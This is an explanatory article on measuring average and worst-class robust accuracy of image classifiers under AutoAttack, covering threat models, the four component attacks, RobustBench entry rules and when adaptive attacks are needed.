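# Reporting average and worst-class robust accuracy under AutoAttack

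## What robust accuracy measures and why papers report two figures

An image classifier is a program, almost always a neural network, that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". An adversarial example is a picture that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that the classifier picks the wrong class, although a person would still recognise what it shows. Classifiers trained in the ordinary way have almost no resistance to such changes. The RobustBench leaderboard, which ranks published defences, includes one of these classifiers for reference. It correctly classifies 94.78% of the unaltered test images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, but none of them when an attacker may change every pixel value by up to 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

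Much research goes into training methods that raise robust accuracy. Papers usually report it for the whole test set, as an average over the classes. A growing number also report it for the worst class, because the defence can barely work on one class even when the average is respectable. Both figures depend heavily on how strong the evaluator's attack was.

### Threat model and robust accuracy

The threat model is the set of changes an attacker may make to an input. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, express it as all valid images within a radius ε of the original. Most papers measure distance by the largest change to any single pixel value, written ℓ∞, so an attacker may change every pixel, but none by more than ε. The usual ℓ∞ radius on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, with pixel values scaled to run from 0 to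 1. The main alternative, ℓ2, limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, so an attacker can concentrate a larger change in a few pixels. In the standard setting, the attacker also knows the whole model, including its weights.

A robust accuracy means little without its threat model. One model that Croce and Hein tested kept about 48% accuracy at a radius of 4/255 and about 10% at 8/255. The radius is a convention. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) explain that researchers pick radii small enough to leave the true class unchanged. They acknowledge that resistance to such small changes is necessary for robustness in any wider sense, but not sufficient.

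Take n test images x₁ to xₙ with true classes y₁ to yₙ. Write f(x) for the class the model predicts and Δ for the set of permitted changes. Then

$$\mathrm{RA}(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\{\,f(x_i+\delta)=y_i\ \text{for every}\ \delta\in\Delta\,\}$$

where the term under the sum is 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. "No change at all" is one of the permitted changes, so an image that the model already gets wrong counts as a failure. Robust accuracy can therefore never exceed ordinary accuracy on unaltered images, which the literature calls clean or standard accuracy.

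The words "for every" make robust accuracy hard to compute. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in all. If each value may move by up to 8 steps in either direction, there are about 17 to the power of 3,072 altered versions, a number with some 3,780 digits. Nobody can try them all, and no known shortcut works in general. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues point out that the exact computation is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, and that exact methods do not scale to networks of useful size.

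Evaluators instead run an attack, which searches for one damaging change to each image. If it finds one, the model is not robust on that image. If it finds none, the model may be robust there, or the search may have missed a damaging change. The share of images that survive an attack is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a weak attack makes a model look more robust than it is.

A better attack can give a very different result. In Croce and Hein's tests, a network from a 2020 paper by Pang and colleagues kept 89.48% accuracy under a gradient-based attack that used the usual cross-entropy loss. The same search algorithm reduced the accuracy to 0% when it used a different loss, aimed at particular wrong classes. An evaluator who had run only the first attack would have concluded that the network was highly robust, although it had no defence against the second.

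Certification methods give a lower bound on robust accuracy by proving, image by image, that no permitted change can cause a misclassification. These bounds are often far below the true figure, especially for models that weren't trained with certification in mind. For a model designed for certification, the lower bound can nearly match the upper bound found by attacks. RobustBench lists one such model with a proven robust accuracy of 32.24% and an attacked accuracy of 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy is known to within half a point. However, its clean accuracy is only 44.73%, and papers report only the upper bound for the top models in the field.

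### How models become robust

Adversarial training is the one family of defences that has held up well. It trains the model on attacked images, and the objective has two nested parts:

$$\min_{f}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\ \mathcal{L}(f(x+\delta),y)\Big]$$

The inner part attacks the current model by looking for the permitted change δ that makes the loss 𝓛 (a measure of how wrong the prediction is) as large as possible. This attack is usually a few steps of projected gradient descent (PGD). Each step moves the pixels in the direction that raises the loss, then brings any that have moved too far back into the permitted range. The outer part then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images. Both parts repeat with the next batch of images, and the attack has to find new changes because the model has changed. Training this way lowers clean accuracy. *VanillaBench*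 (Bunzel, 2026) examined the 98 robust CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench and found a mean clean accuracy of 87.49%, about 7.6 points below ordinarily trained networks of the same or a closely related design.

TRADES, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, is a common variant. It treats robust error as the sum of natural error, where the model misclassifies the unaltered image, and boundary error, where the model classifies that image correctly but a permitted change can push it across a nearby decision boundary. The loss has a term for each. The first is the usual cross-entropy on the clean image. The second penalises the difference (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) between the model's output on the clean image and its output on an attacked version, without using the true class. Adjusting the weight between the terms trades clean accuracy for robustness, or the reverse.

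### The test sets

Three collections of labelled photographs carry nearly all the published comparisons.

| Test set | Classes | Test images | Images per class | Usual ℓ∞ radius |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 8/255 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 10,000 | 100 | 8/255 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 50,000 | 50 | 4/255 |

The ImageNet row describes the validation set, which researchers use for testing. Attacking images of that size takes a lot of computation, so evaluators often use only part of the set. Croce and Hein used 1,000 images, and the example command in the documentation for RobustBench, software by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, uses 5,000. Since ImageNet has 1,000 classes, a sample of 5,000 has an average of five images per class. Having so few matters a great deal for class-wise accuracy but hardly at all for the overall figure.

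### Why AutoAttack became the usual test

Before 2020, researchers who proposed a defence generally also chose the attack used to test it. Most used PGD, which requires choosing a step size and a number of steps, and settings that work on one model can fail on another. Bad settings make robust accuracy look higher than it is, so researchers can overstate it without meaning to and have no obvious reason to suspect the error. Carlini and colleagues published guidelines in 2019 that listed checks to make, but Croce and Hein found that even researchers who tried to follow them could end up with a faulty evaluation.

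Croce and Hein's remedy was AutoAttack, which removes the evaluator's choice of attack by running the same four attacks with the same settings on every model and dataset. Three of them follow the model's gradients in different ways, and the fourth uses only its output scores. An image counts as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under all four.

Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to over 50 models from 35 papers, using the original networks where they could get them and retraining from published code where they could not. For 48 of the 49 deterministic models they report, which always give the same answer to the same input, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for 8. The remaining model came out 0.03 points higher than reported, but its original evaluation had used 180 restarts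 of PGD, which takes far more computation than AutoAttack. Croce and Hein also ran nine evaluations of models with a random component, and all nine gave lower robust accuracy than reported, seven of them by more than 10 points.

Some of the original figures came from only part of the test set, so a gap of about a point need not mean that the original attack was weak, but sampling cannot explain a drop of 30 points. The errors also varied between methods, which distorts comparisons more than uniform inflation would. The standard adversarial training of Madry and colleagues fell only from 47.04% to 44.04%, while a 2019 method called adversarial interpolation training fell from a reported 68.7% to 36.45%. The newer method's reported lead of more than 21 points became a deficit of more than 7 when both methods faced the same test.

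These results largely explain why the field adopted AutoAttack. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes its popularity to its fixed settings, automatic convergence checks and diverse attacks. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) calls it the "de facto standard" while arguing that evaluation at any single radius is brittle. AutoAttack's computing budget also helped, since it was about the same as the average in the original papers.

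Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimal test for any new defence and said they did not consider it the ultimate attack, though later users have sometimes claimed more for it. The figure it produces is an upper bound on a model's robust accuracy. For one of the 49 models they tested, which had a reported accuracy of 52.4%, AutoAttack gave 18.50%. When the RobustBench team later ran one of the four attacks with 30 random restarts instead of one, the figure fell to 7.40%.

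### What RobustBench lists

RobustBench grew out of that re-evaluation. It aims to track which training ideas improve robustness and which only make the usual attacks fail. To keep a standard test meaningful, the organisers accept only models that have useful gradients, contain no randomness, and do not run an optimisation procedure while classifying, because defences that break these rules often just obstruct the attack. A new entry needs a public paper and normally the model's weights, so that the organisers can repeat the evaluation.

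For each model, the leaderboard shows the standard accuracy, the robust accuracy under AutoAttack, and the best known robust accuracy, which is the lowest figure any attack has produced. Other columns show whether the AutoAttack result may be unreliable, whether training used extra data, which architecture the network has, and where the work was published.

A WideResNet-94-16 that Bartoldson and colleagues presented in 2024 ranks first on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% clean accuracy. The network is very large and was trained with 300 million additional synthetic images. It also ranked first in June 2026, when *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) gave the rankings of the models it tested. The top RobustBench entry for CIFAR-100 at the same radius has 42.66% robust accuracy.

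MeanSparse, the second entry on the leaderboard, adds an operation to Bartoldson's network and scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, about a point and a half above the original network's 73.71%. An attack adapted to the added operation lowers MeanSparse's accuracy to 73.10%, slightly below the original network's. The leaderboard ranks models by the best known figure, which for MeanSparse is 73.10%, so 75.28% does not count as the record. Bunzel sorted by the AutoAttack column and therefore names MeanSparse as the most robust model on CIFAR-10.

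### Why the average is not enough

All the figures so far pool the classes. On a test set with equally many images per class, average robust accuracy is the mean of the class-wise robust accuracies, and very different class-wise accuracies can have the same mean. Suppose a new method raises five CIFAR-10 classes by 3 points each, lowers the weakest by 5 and leaves the other four unchanged. The average rises by 1 point, which the paper can report as an improvement.

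The differences between classes are very large. In *To be Robust or to be Fair*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) trained a PreAct ResNet-18, a fairly small network, on CIFAR-10 with PGD adversarial training, then attacked it with PGD at 8/255. Its robust accuracy was 43.6% on average, 65.7% for cars and 17.6% for cats. These accuracies are upper bounds, and a stronger attack than PGD would presumably lower them. They found similar disparities with a larger network, a dataset of house numbers and other robust training methods.

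Ordinary training leaves only small differences by comparison. In the same experiments the error of an ordinarily trained network on clean images was around 7% in every class, give or take 5 points. Adversarial training pushed the error on clean dog images from 10.0% to 26.9% and on cars only from 1.8% to 6.1%. So the classes that were already hardest lost the most clean accuracy, and they also gained the least robustness. (The ordinary network's robust error was equal across classes as well, but only because it was 100% everywhere. There is nothing fair about that, and it makes a poor baseline for robust disparity.)

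Xu and colleagues offer a small mathematical model of how this could happen. It has two classes, each a Gaussian cloud of points, one tight and one more spread out. The best linear classifier already makes more mistakes on the spread-out class. An attacker can then move every point by up to ε in each coordinate. The worst attack shifts each cloud towards the other, so the best robust classifier is the one that would be best if the two centres were closer together. Xu and colleagues prove that its boundary is closer to the spread-out class than the ordinary classifier's, so it makes fewer mistakes on clean points from the tight class and more on clean points from the spread-out one. Robust training can therefore produce the disparity without any imbalance in the data, but the proof covers only a linear classifier on two Gaussian classes and doesn't establish whether the same mechanism operates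 in deep networks.

Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, studied the same disparity and explained why it matters for security. Average robust accuracy measures robustness against an attacker who takes test images as they come, but a real attacker can concentrate on the most vulnerable class. This matters little if that class is "cat", but they ask what happens if it is "human" in a self-driving car's vision system. The argument depends on the attacker having some choice over which inputs to attack. An attacker with complete choice would pick the single most vulnerable image, and no current model offers much protection against that. Worst-class robust accuracy suits the cases in between, where an attacker or bad luck determines the class of object but not the exact image.

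Xu and colleagues and Benz and colleagues agree that adversarial training widens the differences between classes, but they disagree about ordinary models. Xu and colleagues call the differences in those models negligible, while Benz and colleagues find that they are already present. The disagreement seems to be mostly about whether to measure the gap as a difference or a ratio. In Xu and colleagues' own results, the ordinary network's error was 11.3% on cats and 1.8% on cars, a gap of under 10 points but a ratio of about six to one.

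Benz and colleagues also looked for the cause of the weakness by comparing the class-by-class pattern of clean accuracy across network designs. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two patterns match exactly. On CIFAR-10, every pair of designs scored above 0.93. Changing the optimiser, the learning-rate schedule or the weight decay also hardly altered the pattern, with similarities above 0.97. They conclude that the cause lies mainly in the data, where cats and dogs share many visual features and are therefore hard to tell apart. If that is right, changing the architecture will not eliminate the weak class.

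A higher average robust accuracy often comes with less variation between classes, but doesn't guarantee it. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues broke down the ℓ∞ models in their collection by class and found that those with higher robust accuracy generally had less spread between classes, relative to their mean. MART, a variant of adversarial training, was one exception, with a noticeably larger spread than other methods with a similar robust accuracy of around 57%. Someone choosing between those models by leaderboard rank would miss this difference, because the leaderboard has no per-class figures. To find it, they would have to get the weights and run the attack again, recording the true class of each image with its result.

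## Running AutoAttack and telling when its result cannot be trusted

AutoAttack takes a model, a set of images with their true classes, and a radius. The model must return its logits, which are the class scores before conversion into probabilities. The software runs four attacks in a fixed order: APGD with the cross-entropy loss, APGD with the targeted DLR loss, targeted FAB, and Square Attack.

For most adversarially trained networks, AutoAttack's second attack alone gives nearly the same robust accuracy as the full ensemble. On the 15 most robust CIFAR-10 models that Croce and Hein tested at 8/255, the two differed by at most 0.3 points. The other attacks matter mainly when something about a model defeats gradient-based search, which is also when AutoAttack's result is most likely to be wrong.

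### APGD

Ordinary PGD uses a fixed step size, and Croce and Hein found that its loss tends to level off after a few iterations, regardless of how many the user allows. Auto-PGD (APGD) starts with a very large step and shrinks it when progress stalls, so the user sets only the number of iterations.

Write f for the loss as a function of the image, P for the operation that moves an image back into the permitted set, and η for the step size. Under an ℓ∞ threat model, each iteration computes

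$$z^{(k+1)}=P\big(x^{(k)}+\eta^{(k)}\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla f(x^{(k)})\big)$$

$$x^{(k+1)}=P\big(x^{(k)}+0.75\,(z^{(k+1)}-x^{(k)})+0.25\,(x^{(k)}-x^{(k-1)})\big)$$

The first line is a normal PGD step. The second takes three quarters of that step and adds a quarter of the previous move, which gives the search some momentum. (For ℓ2, APGD replaces the sign with the gradient scaled to unit length.)

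The step size starts at 2ε, the full width of the range in which a pixel value may move. APGD reconsiders it at fixed checkpoints, which for a run of 100 iterations fall at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step if either of these conditions holds:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The step size did not change at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not improved since then.

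The first condition detects a search that keeps overshooting. The second detects one that cycles, where many steps raise the loss but none beats the earlier best. After each halving, APGD returns to the point with the highest loss so far, because small steps only search nearby. Seven halvings reduce the step from 2ε to ε/64.

Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD, using three step sizes, each with and without momentum. APGD beat the best of the six on 32 of 43 models with the cross-entropy loss and on 35 of 43 with DLR. But the gain was modest. With cross-entropy, the most dependable version of PGD reduced average robust accuracy to 54.84%, and APGD reduced it to 54.00%. Switching APGD from cross-entropy to DLR lowered the average to 48.53%, so changing the loss had several times the effect of changing the step-size rule.

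### Why AutoAttack needs a second loss

Write z for the logits, y for the true class and p for the probabilities that the model computes from the logits. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE}=(p_y-1)\,\nabla_x z_y+\sum_{i\neq y}p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

If the model is extremely confident in the true class, p_y is almost 1 and every other probability is almost 0, so all the terms are nearly zero. Computers usually do this arithmetic in single precision, which rounds very small numbers to exactly zero. The sign of zero is zero, so the attack has no direction to move in.

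A model can become this confident without becoming any more robust. Multiplying all the logits by 100 leaves every prediction unchanged, on clean and altered images alike, so the true robust accuracy stays the same. The cross-entropy attack, however, can stop working completely. Take a model with four classes, of which the first is correct:

| Logits | Probability of the true class | Largest factor in the cross-entropy gradient | DLR loss |
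| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5, 3, 1, 0 | 0.86 | 0.14 | −0.5 |
| 500, 300, 100, 0 | 1, to within about 10⁻⁸⁷ | 0 after rounding | −0.5 |

The last column shows the remedy that Croce and Hein proposed, the difference of logits ratio:

$$\mathrm{DLR}=\frac{m-z_y}{s_1-s_3}$$

Here m is the highest logit of any wrong class, and s₁ and s₃ are the highest and third-highest logits overall. For the logits in the first row, the loss is (3 − 5)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Rescaling the logits multiplies the numerator and the denominator by the same number, so the loss and its gradient don't change. The loss lies between −1 and 0 while the model is right, and becomes positive when the model is wrong.

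This happens with published defences. Atzmon and colleagues released a model in 2019 with a clean accuracy of 81.30%. APGD with cross-entropy lowered accuracy only to 79.67%, while targeted DLR lowered it to 41.16%. Croce and Hein traced the failure to the scale of the logits. In the original model nearly every entry of the gradient was zero, and dividing the logits by a constant made ordinary PGD far more effective.

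AutoAttack uses a targeted form of the loss, which pushes the image towards a chosen wrong class t:

$$\text{Targeted DLR}=\frac{z_t-z_y}{s_1-\tfrac{1}{2}(s_3+s_4)}$$

Here s₄ is the fourth-highest logit. The denominator has to differ from the earlier one because, if the target were the class with the third-highest logit, the original denominator would equal the numerator with its sign reversed. The loss would then be stuck at −1, leaving the attack no gradient to follow.

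For each image, AutoAttack's targeted attack picks the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the unaltered image and runs 100 iterations towards each. It succeeds if the model assigns the image to any wrong class. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, Croce and Hein found that the targeted attack did better than the untargeted loss with five random restarts on 35 of 36 models. The difference was usually 1 to 5 points, but for one model robust accuracy was 48.41% under the untargeted attack and 35.93% under the targeted one.

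Nine targets cover every wrong class on CIFAR-10, but only 9 of 99 on CIFAR-100 and 9 of 999 on ImageNet. The limit keeps computation from growing with the number of classes, and the top-scoring wrong classes are presumably the easiest to reach. On datasets with many classes, though, the targeted attacks never try most of the wrong classes. Only APGD with cross-entropy and Square Attack make up for this, because they accept any wrong class from the start.

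### FAB and Square Attack

FAB, short for Fast Adaptive Boundary, searches for the smallest change that causes a mistake. It treats the boundary between the true class and a target class as locally flat, moves towards it, and repeats. The image fails if that change is no larger than ε. The original untargeted FAB needs the gradient of every class score at every iteration, which takes too much computation with hundreds of classes. AutoAttack therefore uses the targeted version, again with 100 iterations for each of nine target classes.

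Square Attack alters randomly placed square patches of the image and keeps a change if the model's output scores show that it brings the model closer to a mistake. It queries the model up to 5,000 times per image. On typical adversarially trained networks it is the weakest of the four attacks, but because it doesn't use gradients, it can work on models whose gradients are useless.

Croce and Hein also ran each attack separately on the whole test set. Four of the CIFAR-10 models they tested show why the ensemble includes more than one attack. Carmon and colleagues (2019) used fairly conventional adversarial training with extra unlabelled images. The model by Atzmon and colleagues is the one with the badly scaled logits. Wang and Zhang (2019) used a variant called bilateral adversarial training. Xiao and colleagues (2020) built a network with k-winners-take-all activations, which keep only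 the largest activations in each layer and set the rest to zero. The figures are robust accuracies in percent, at a radius of 8/255 or the almost identical 0.031.

| Model | Clean | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | Targeted FAB | Square Attack | All four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carmon and colleagues | 89.69 | 61.74 | 59.54 | 60.12 | 66.63 | 59.53 |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 81.30 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 |
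| Wang and Zhang | 92.80 | 59.09 | 33.61 | 31.19 | 64.22 | 29.35 |
| Xiao and colleagues | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |

For the Carmon model, the other three attacks together broke only one image in 10,000 that targeted DLR had not. For the Wang and Zhang model, robust accuracy under all four attacks combined is almost 2 points lower than under the best single attack, because different attacks succeed on different images. On the Xiao model, FAB did not lower accuracy, and the gradient-free attack was the strongest by a wide margin.

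### How the four results combine

AutoAttack runs its four attacks in sequence. The first runs on the images that the model classifies correctly when unaltered, and each later attack runs only on the images that withstood the earlier ones. An image counts as robust only if it withstands all four, so adding an attack can lower robust accuracy but never raise it.

The documentation for RobustBench, by Croce and colleagues, includes a small run that shows how AutoAttack updates robust accuracy after each attack. It uses the Carmon model, 50 test images and just two attacks, APGD with cross-entropy and then APGD with untargeted DLR. The model classifies 46 of the 50 clean images correctly. The first attack succeeds on 19 of those, leaving 27, or 54% of the 50. The second attack runs only on these 27 and succeeds on one, leaving 26, or 52%.

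DLR ran only on the images that cross-entropy had failed on, so this log is not evidence that DLR is a weak attack. A standard run can't show how strong each attack is on its own, or whether an image that the first attack broke would have survived the others. The software has a separate option for measuring this, which runs each attack on the full set.

The sequential design saves a lot of computation on weak models. An image that survives to the end goes through 100 iterations of APGD with cross-entropy, 900 with targeted DLR, 900 of FAB and up to 5,000 queries by Square Attack. An image that is misclassified early skips the remaining attacks. In tests under ℓ∞, *Adversarial Frontiers* recorded 192 forward and backward passes for a model with no robustness and 6,691 for one with a robust accuracy of about 68%.

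### Versions of AutoAttack

"We used AutoAttack" can mean several different things. Croce and Hein (2020), in *AutoAttack*, the documentation for their software, list these versions:

| Version | What it runs |
| --- | --- |
| standard | The four attacks with the settings above |
| plus | The standard attacks, with five restarts for APGD with cross-entropy, and also untargeted APGD-DLR and untargeted FAB with five restarts each |
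| rand | APGD with cross-entropy and with untargeted DLR, averaging each gradient over 20 passes, for models with a random component |
| custom | Whatever the user selects |

The standard version also changed in August 2020. Before then, it used the untargeted forms of DLR and FAB, so robust accuracy reported earlier may be higher than the current version would give, even if the paper names the version correctly.

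Researchers often shorten AutoAttack to save time. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* leaves out FAB and reduces the number of steps from 100 to 40, and its figures are about 0.5 points higher than those on RobustBench. The paper discloses the change and applies the same reduced attack to its baselines, so its comparisons remain fair. But half a point is about the gap between the third and fourth models on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, which have 71.59% and 71.07%. Comparing a new method's reduced-attack figure with official figures for older methods could therefore move the new method up a place.

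Other implementations differ from the original in ways the user may not notice. The Torchattacks library has its own APGD, which runs 10 steps by default instead of 100, and this weakens the attack. Its targeted version aims at every incorrect class, which on CIFAR-100 means 99 classes instead of the original's nine, and the additional targets strengthen the attack.

A paper's description of the attack may not match what its authors ran. *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (Gupta, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes AutoAttack's first component as APGD with the Carlini-Wagner loss, although the standard version uses cross-entropy. This is most likely a slip in the text, but a reader can't tell without the code. A paper should therefore state the version, the implementation and any changed settings.

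### Three kinds of model that RobustBench excludes

The standard version of AutoAttack assumes that gradients are useful to an attacker and that the model gives the same output every time it gets the same input. RobustBench's entry rules follow from these assumptions, and Croce and colleagues give a separate reason for each rule.

Croce and colleagues exclude models with zero gradients. For example, if a model first rounds its inputs to a few levels, a tiny change to a pixel usually doesn't change the rounded value, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Only attacks that don't use gradients, or that replace the rounding step with a smooth approximation, can then make progress. Gradient-free attacks are generally weaker, and attacks that use an approximation are hard to standardise because each defence needs a different one. Croce and colleagues also say they know of no such defence with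 competitive robustness.

If a model is randomised, for example by adding noise to its input, the same altered image may fool it on one run and not on the next, so it's unclear what surviving the attack means. Attackers normally average the gradient over many runs, as the rand version does, but this isn't always enough. Croce and Hein left FAB out of their tests on such models because it stops right at the decision boundary, where a little noise can undo the attack. Square Attack also did poorly. On one randomised model with a reported robust accuracy of 47.6%, they measured 79.32% under Square Attack alone and 9.92% under the combined evaluation. RobustBench does not rule out that randomness can help, and some methods use it to prove robustness.

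The third exclusion covers models that solve an optimisation problem each time they classify an image, for example to clean the image first. An attacker would have to compute gradients through every step of that optimisation, which is very difficult or very slow. Attacks on these models usually need loss functions written by hand.

The rules may exclude some defences that work, and Croce and colleagues acknowledge this bias. They say they will relax the rules if someone develops a reliable standard test for the excluded types. AutoAttack still produces a robust accuracy for a model that breaks the rules, but since September 2021 the software has printed a warning when it detects one. A paper that reports this accuracy anyway needs other evidence to support it.

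### The Square Attack warning

AutoAttack can overestimate a model's robustness even when the model follows all three rules. The Xiao model's reported robust accuracy of 52.4% fell to 18.50% under AutoAttack and later to 7.40%. Each layer of this model keeps only its largest activations, so a small change to the image can change which activations are kept and make the output jump. Gradients describe the output only up to the next jump, so they're a poor guide for an attacker.

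Square Attack doesn't depend on gradients, but a single run of 5,000 queries was not enough to find most of the weak points. The 7.40% came from using 30 random restarts. Croce and Hein had seen the same effect on 500 images, where doubling the queries and using 10 restarts reduced robust accuracy under Square Attack alone from about 20% to 8.0%. In both cases, the evaluators only had to run an existing attack for longer.

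Square Attack lowered robust accuracy by more than 10 points after the three gradient-based attacks had finished, which should have raised suspicion. Gradient-based attacks use full knowledge of the model, so they should do at least as well as Square Attack, which uses only the model's output scores. If Square Attack does better, the gradient-based attacks have probably failed. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points, which is 20 images on the full CIFAR-10 test set. When Croce and colleagues published their paper, the Xiao model was the only leaderboard entry with this flag.

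The size of the drop does not tell us how much error remains. On eight of the nine models that Croce and Hein tested on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Square Attack was the strongest of the four attacks. One of the eight had a proven robust accuracy of at least 93.32%. AutoAttack gave 93.96%, which was too high by at most 0.64 points, although the best gradient-based attack alone had only lowered accuracy to 94.88%. Such a model might well trigger the warning even though its AutoAttack figure is nearly right.

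The absence of a warning from AutoAttack is weaker evidence of a reliable result than people tend to assume. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) argues that because AutoAttack includes Square Attack, defences that merely obscure the gradient are unlikely to inflate its results. That is reasonable for a conventionally trained network but too strong as a general rule. Including Square Attack exposed the problem with the Xiao model but still left its robust accuracy 11 points too high. A defence that defeats both gradient-based and score-based attacks won't trigger the warning at all. Croce and colleagues cite a known trivial defence that defeats gradient-based attacks and some score-based ones.

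### How tight AutoAttack still is

The standard version of AutoAttack has used the same four attacks since August 2020, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes AutoAttack as the standard tool of RobustBench. Attack researchers have therefore had about six years to develop stronger attacks than these four.

Plain PGD is still no substitute for AutoAttack. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that a quickly trained CIFAR-10 network had 51.31% accuracy under 50 steps of PGD at 8/255, but 42.43% under AutoAttack. The difference of almost 9 points is much larger than the gains reported for most new training methods.

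Attacks stronger than AutoAttack have been harder to find, at least for ℓ∞. Researchers behind some of the top entries on the early leaderboard also ran the MultiTargeted attack on top of AutoAttack. It lowered the best model's robust accuracy from 66.58% to 66.56% and the third-best's from 64.64% to 64.58%.

*Adversarial Frontiers* contains the most systematic recent comparison. Scionis, Melis and colleagues assembled a pool of attacks that search for the smallest successful change to each image. They used 17 robust models to choose which attacks to include and how much computation to give each, then tested the resulting ensembles on 13 other models. Each test used 1,000 images. The table compares AutoAttack with the largest ensemble, which had a budget of 12,000 passes per image.

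| Threat model | Mean difference on the 13 new models | New models on which the ensemble was at least as strong | Largest improvement over AutoAttack on any of the 30 models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ℓ∞ | AutoAttack 0.2 points lower | 5 | 0.5 points |
| ℓ1 | Ensemble 0.6 points lower | 10 | 2.5 points |
| ℓ2 | Ensemble 1.5 points lower | 13 | 4.8 points |

For ℓ∞, AutoAttack was slightly stronger on average and used far fewer passes. The ensemble with the fewest passes (4,000) was only about 0.3 points weaker than AutoAttack on average, but 1.5 points weaker on one ImageNet model. It could be used for a first look at a robust model, but not for a published figure.

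The ℓ2 result is less bad than it looks, because the 4.8-point gap comes from an ImageNet model trained against ℓ∞ changes, not ℓ2 ones. Its robust accuracy fell from 20.3% under AutoAttack to 15.5% under the ensemble. All the ImageNet models in the comparison were trained against ℓ∞ changes. On the four CIFAR-10 models trained only against ℓ2 changes, AutoAttack and the ensemble agreed to within 0.1 points. So AutoAttack seems to give a close estimate when a model is tested against the kind of change it was trained to resist, but can overestimate robust accuracy by several points otherwise. This matters for papers that present robustness to "unseen" threat models as a bonus.

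The ensembles in this comparison rely heavily on an adapted version of APGD, so they may miss some of the same adversarial examples as AutoAttack. They also target at most nine wrong classes per image, as AutoAttack does, so they can't show whether targeting more would lower the measured robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 or ImageNet. Every attack in the pool follows gradients, so the comparison provides little evidence about defences that obscure them.

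A tight robust accuracy estimate also applies to only one radius. When Scionis and colleagues ran AutoAttack over a range of ℓ2 radii, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places in the ranking. Under ℓ∞, all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two places. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training* reports results at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, which takes little extra work once the evaluation is set up.

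AutoAttack is too strong for some purposes. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compares image classifiers on many qualities besides robustness, most of which had no adversarial training. AutoAttack pushed nearly all of these classifiers below 10% accuracy, so the paper switched to simpler attacks that left visible differences between models. Those differences may be informative, but the accuracies are much looser upper bounds on robust accuracy and don't belong in a table next to AutoAttack figures.

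### When a defence needs an adaptive attack

AutoAttack's serious failures mostly involve defences that do something unusual to the signal an attacker relies on. The remedy is an adaptive attack, which is designed for a particular defence. The known overestimates of robust accuracy vary a lot in size. Accounting for MeanSparse's added operation lowered its robust accuracy by about 2 points. For the Xiao model, whose output changes abruptly, extra restarts lowered it by 11 points.

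Defences that alter the output scores can lose even more. AAA-sine, a 2022 defence against attackers who can query the model but not see its weights, remaps the scores to mislead attackers who follow them. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) reports that an attacker can get around this by minimising the usual loss until several attempts in a row bring no improvement, then maximising it instead, and continuing to alternate. This reduces accuracy under attack from 61.7% to 41.5%. The experiment did not involve AutoAttack, but Square Attack follows the same kind of scores and could be misled in the same way.

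An adaptive attack on a more complicated defence has to deal with each part of it. *ATAC* (2025) proposes a correction step for CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The step compares several altered copies of an incoming image and makes a correction only if a score computed from them passes a threshold. The paper also presents two attacks that use full knowledge of the copies, the threshold and the size of the correction. One pushes the score over the threshold to trigger the correction while searching for a change that makes the corrected output wrong. An attack that treats the model as an ordinary network would have neither goal.

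Automated checks can help decide whether this work is necessary. Gupta and colleagues used Indicators of Attack Failures, a package that checks for known problems in gradient-based attack runs, such as a search that hasn't converged. *Auto-ART* (2026) screens a model before the main evaluation and compares gradient-based with score-based attacks, much as AutoAttack's own warning does, using a threshold of 0.15. If this means 15 points of accuracy, it is very lenient. The Xiao model could have passed, since the best gradient-based attack on it and Square Attack were only 12 points apart.

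For a standard network with ordinary adversarial training, tested under the threat model used in training, the evidence suggests that AutoAttack gives a robust accuracy within a few tenths of a percentage point of that found by the best known attacks, so an adaptive attack is optional. It becomes necessary if the model breaks one of RobustBench's three rules, if the Square Attack warning appears, or if the method changes how the model computes its answer at test time. In these cases, a sensible first step is to run the existing attacks with more restarts and iterations. If robust accuracy keeps falling, the original figure was too high.

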